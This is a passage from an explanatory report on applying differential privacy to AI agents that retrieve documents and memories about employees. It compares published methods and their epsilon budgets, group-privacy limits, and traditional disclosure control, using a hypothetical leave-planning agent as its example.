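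At epsilon 1, the private method scored 2.82 on average, compared with 2.75 for a model that used only public conversations from a different website. The public-only model did better on two of the three measures of word overlap. The private method had 1,300 public conversations from the same source as the private ones, so even its small advantage may not have come from the private data. Each new answer also adds to the total epsilon, whereas reusing a finished set of synthetic examples does not.

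### Retrieval over many people's documents

An agent that searches a firm's files retrieves different documents for each question, so the department can't prepare one private set of examples in advance. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang and Wang, 2026) describes a method that applies privacy protection to each question separately. The method retrieves 80 documents, has a model answer the question from each one separately, and counts how many answers contain each word. It releases the most common words only if a noisy test finds a clear gap between their counts and the next highest count. The model then writes the final answer from the question and those words, without the documents.

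On 100 factual questions, Llama 3.2 3B scored 21.67 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers when it used no documents. The private method raised this to 22.55 at epsilon 2 and 25.18 at epsilon 8. At epsilon 1, the method was often no better than using no documents, because the test released few or no words. Tang and Wang set delta at one in 10,000, which is far above one divided by the number of passages in the database (21 million), so the formal guarantee is weaker than the epsilons suggest.

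The leave planner would have to answer many questions. If each of 100 questions used an epsilon of 10, the total by simple addition would be 1,000. *PRIVATE-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving each document its own privacy budget. A question draws only on the budgets of documents relevant enough to retrieve, and a document becomes unavailable once its budget runs out. In the main experiments, each document could contribute to only one question, which kept the total epsilon at 10 no matter how many questions were asked.

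In most tests with this budget, models using the method answered 100 questions more accurately than models without documents. Running a single-question method repeatedly required a total epsilon above 1,000 to do as well. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and most of the tests used Wikipedia, parts of which may have been in their training data.

The method works less well when questions overlap. For unrelated questions, 72 to 79 per cent of the documents retrieved were among the 50 most relevant, but for linked questions this fell to 17.6 per cent. A second version of the method, which uses some of the budget to set a relevance threshold for each question, raised the figure for linked questions to 40.7 per cent. Managers' questions are likely to be linked, because several people may ask about the same absence in the same week. If someone repeats a question exactly,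 the answers after the first may be poor. Wu and colleagues suggest reusing earlier answers, which requires no extra epsilon.

### Synthetic and rewritten text

The department could instead create a synthetic version of its whole document collection and let the agent search that freely. Wu and colleagues tested this too. In many settings, answers were worse with the synthetic collection than with no documents, even at epsilon 200. The generator reproduced the style and subject matter of the originals but not their facts, so the leave planner couldn't use a synthetic collection to find out when Ana returns.

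Word-by-word rewriting protects a single text without needing other, similar texts. It replaces words at random, so it can destroy the content. At its strictest setting, it removed every pair of facts that Li and colleagues measured. Looser settings preserve more, but if each word has its own epsilon, the total epsilon for a 200-word message is 200 times as large.

### One person's memories

An agent that stores information about one person can reveal a fact about them through many individually harmless answers. In *DP-MemView*, Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) imagine a meal-planning app that asks a user's personal agent for advice. The agent has a record of the user's diabetes and never mentions it, but its repeated suggestions of low-sugar meals reveal the condition. *DP-MemView* applies differential privacy with a single privacy budget that covers one protected attribute, such as diabetes,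 for the whole conversation.

In this system, the model that writes the answers never sees the memories. Trusted software reads them and scores each instruction on a fixed list, such as "give blood-sugar-conscious advice", for how well it fits. It then picks one at random, favouring higher scores. Every choice uses some of the privacy budget for each attribute the memories might reveal. When a budget runs out, the software gives a generic instruction instead.

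The main test used a budget of 2 for conversations of 16 questions. One version of the system divided this budget into three equal parts, so it could make only three choices that depended on a given attribute. Because these choices are randomised, the software would choose the better of two instructions just 58 per cent of the time, even if one had the highest possible score and the other the lowest.

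Kim and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell whether a conversation came from a user with the attribute, scoring it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across three models, it scored between 0.49 and 0.54 for this version, compared with 0.84 to 0.94 when the models read the raw memories. The private answers also suited the user's needs better than generic ones, scoring about 0.51 out of 1, compared with 0.38 to 0.43. But they included more advice for a condition the user did not have, scoring about 0.12 to 0.14 on that measure, compared with 0.03 to 0.07 for generic answers.

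An occasional low-sugar recipe does little harm to someone without diabetes. A similar system for the leave planner might choose how much sympathy to express in a message, but it couldn't decide whom to replace and when.

The accounting also has to include every step that uses private data. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) works out the privacy budget for an agent that rewrites its own instructions using a person's history. The agent may produce four candidate instructions with up to eight attempts each, at epsilon 0.025 per attempt. The 32 attempts add up to 0.8, and choosing among the candidates adds 0.3, for a total of 1.1 before the agent reads any memories to answer a question. Failed attempts and retries count in full, so if the leave planner's software counted only successful answers, its recorded epsilon would be too low.

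### Secrets that many records reveal

Protecting one record does not hide a fact that appears in many. If a procedure limits disclosure to epsilon for one record, the limit for a group of *k* records is *k* times epsilon. Suppose ten colleagues have each sent an email mentioning Ana's operation, and the retrieval system protects each email at epsilon 1. The limit for all ten is 10, which allows near certainty about the operation. Deleting any one email would change little, because the other nine contain the same fact.

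Tang and Wang's method can let such a fact through. It releases words that are common to the answers from many documents, because no single document could have changed the result. If a manager asked why Ana was away and 30 of the retrieved emails mentioned a hospital, "hospital" would probably be among those words. The method would then have revealed why she was away while still meeting its guarantee for every email.

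The custodian can try to protect everything about Ana as one unit. Kim and colleagues do this by grouping all the memories that could reveal an attribute, alone or together. Their guarantee fails for any memory left out of the group, so the department would have to recognise, as it must when redacting text, that a taxi booking to a clinic reveals an illness. Larger groups also leave less useful information. If most of a firm's emails related to Ana's absence, hiding the absence would mean hiding most of what the agent could learn from them.

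### The dispute over large epsilons

Researchers disagree about which values of epsilon offer meaningful protection. Joo and colleagues call epsilon 1 strong, 3 moderate and 8 weak, while Wu and colleagues describe about 10 as a practical budget. At epsilon 10, the formal limit would allow an agent to answer a yes-or-no question about Ana correctly 99.995 per cent of the time.

Defenders of large epsilons can point out that the limit describes the worst case, in which an intruder knows every record except one and sees the most revealing possible output. Real attackers may learn much less. Wu and colleagues asked 30 questions about each document to find out whether it was in a medical collection. The attack's score, on the same scale as Kim and colleagues' classifier, fell from about 0.6 without protection to about 0.5 at epsilon 10. Bhusal and colleagues reduced a similar attack's score from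 0.94 on real examples to 0.52 at epsilon 4. They also tried to extract email addresses from private messages and recovered none at epsilon 1, 4 or 8.

Critics can answer that these tests show only that particular attacks failed. A custodian who relies on them gives up the main attraction of differential privacy, protection against attacks nobody has tried. Wu and colleagues' attack was also weak to begin with, so it had little room to show a difference. In Kim and colleagues' tests, raising epsilon from 2 to 8 increased the classifier's score from 0.49 to 0.61, so a large epsilon can allow measurable leakage.

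The critics are right that an epsilon of 10 does not justify a custodian's promise that nobody can learn whether Ana is ill. Differential privacy may still be worth using, because it limits each record's influence and keeps a running total of privacy loss. But the department should judge its safety by an intruder test, as it would for any other disclosure control method.

### Compared with disclosure control

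| | Traditional disclosure control | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Usually a property of the release, such as a minimum count | A limit on how much one record can change the probability of any output |
| Assumptions about the intruder | Particular knowledge, skills and resources | None about knowledge, but the custodian must choose the right unit to protect |
| Many queries | Checks against earlier releases, usually with no overall total | Epsilons add up to a known maximum |
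| Effect on the task | Missing or less precise values, and sometimes altered ones | Random errors, which matter most for small groups |
| Explanation | Simple rules, but protection that is hard to quantify | A precise number that few people can interpret |

The two approaches overlap less than their shared use of noise suggests. Dwork and colleagues show that a procedure without randomness can't be differentially private unless it ignores the data. A rule such as "withhold every count below five" therefore has no finite epsilon, even with a higher threshold. Such a rule can still be the better choice for a table the department releases once to a known reader, because every published figure is true.

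The case for differential privacy is stronger when the custodian can't predict what intruders will know. The US National Institutes of Health used to let researchers publish summary statistics from genetic studies without restriction. In 2008, researchers showed that the assumption about intruders behind this policy was wrong, because someone who had a person's genome could use the statistics to work out whether that person had taken part in a study. According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, the agency began restricting access within weeks.

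Differential privacy protects only data that pass through the noisy procedure. Lahjouji and Colaco list it as at least partly effective against inferences drawn from combined outputs, but not against an agent that states a secret directly, exposes it in an intermediate step or breaks a policy on who may receive it. They add that nobody has yet worked out how to combine a privacy budget with access rules and other protections into one guarantee that covers an agent's whole task. The leave planner might stay within its budget for noisy counts and still copy the reason for an absence into a booking form.

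The protection is hard to explain with either approach. The Census Bureau kept some details of its record swapping secret, so outsiders couldn't fully check the method. A custodian can publish the method and epsilon of a differentially private tool without weakening it, but readers may not know what the number means. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that a software vendor might promise to make re-identification impossible. The agency's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) are meant to help organisations assess such claims.

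The personnel department could describe the query tool to employees without using the word "epsilon". It could tell them that all the tool's answers in a year can together raise a colleague's odds of correctly guessing whether an employee is on medical leave by a factor of at most 2.7. It should add that this limit doesn't cover the dates, emails and calendar entries that the agent also uses.
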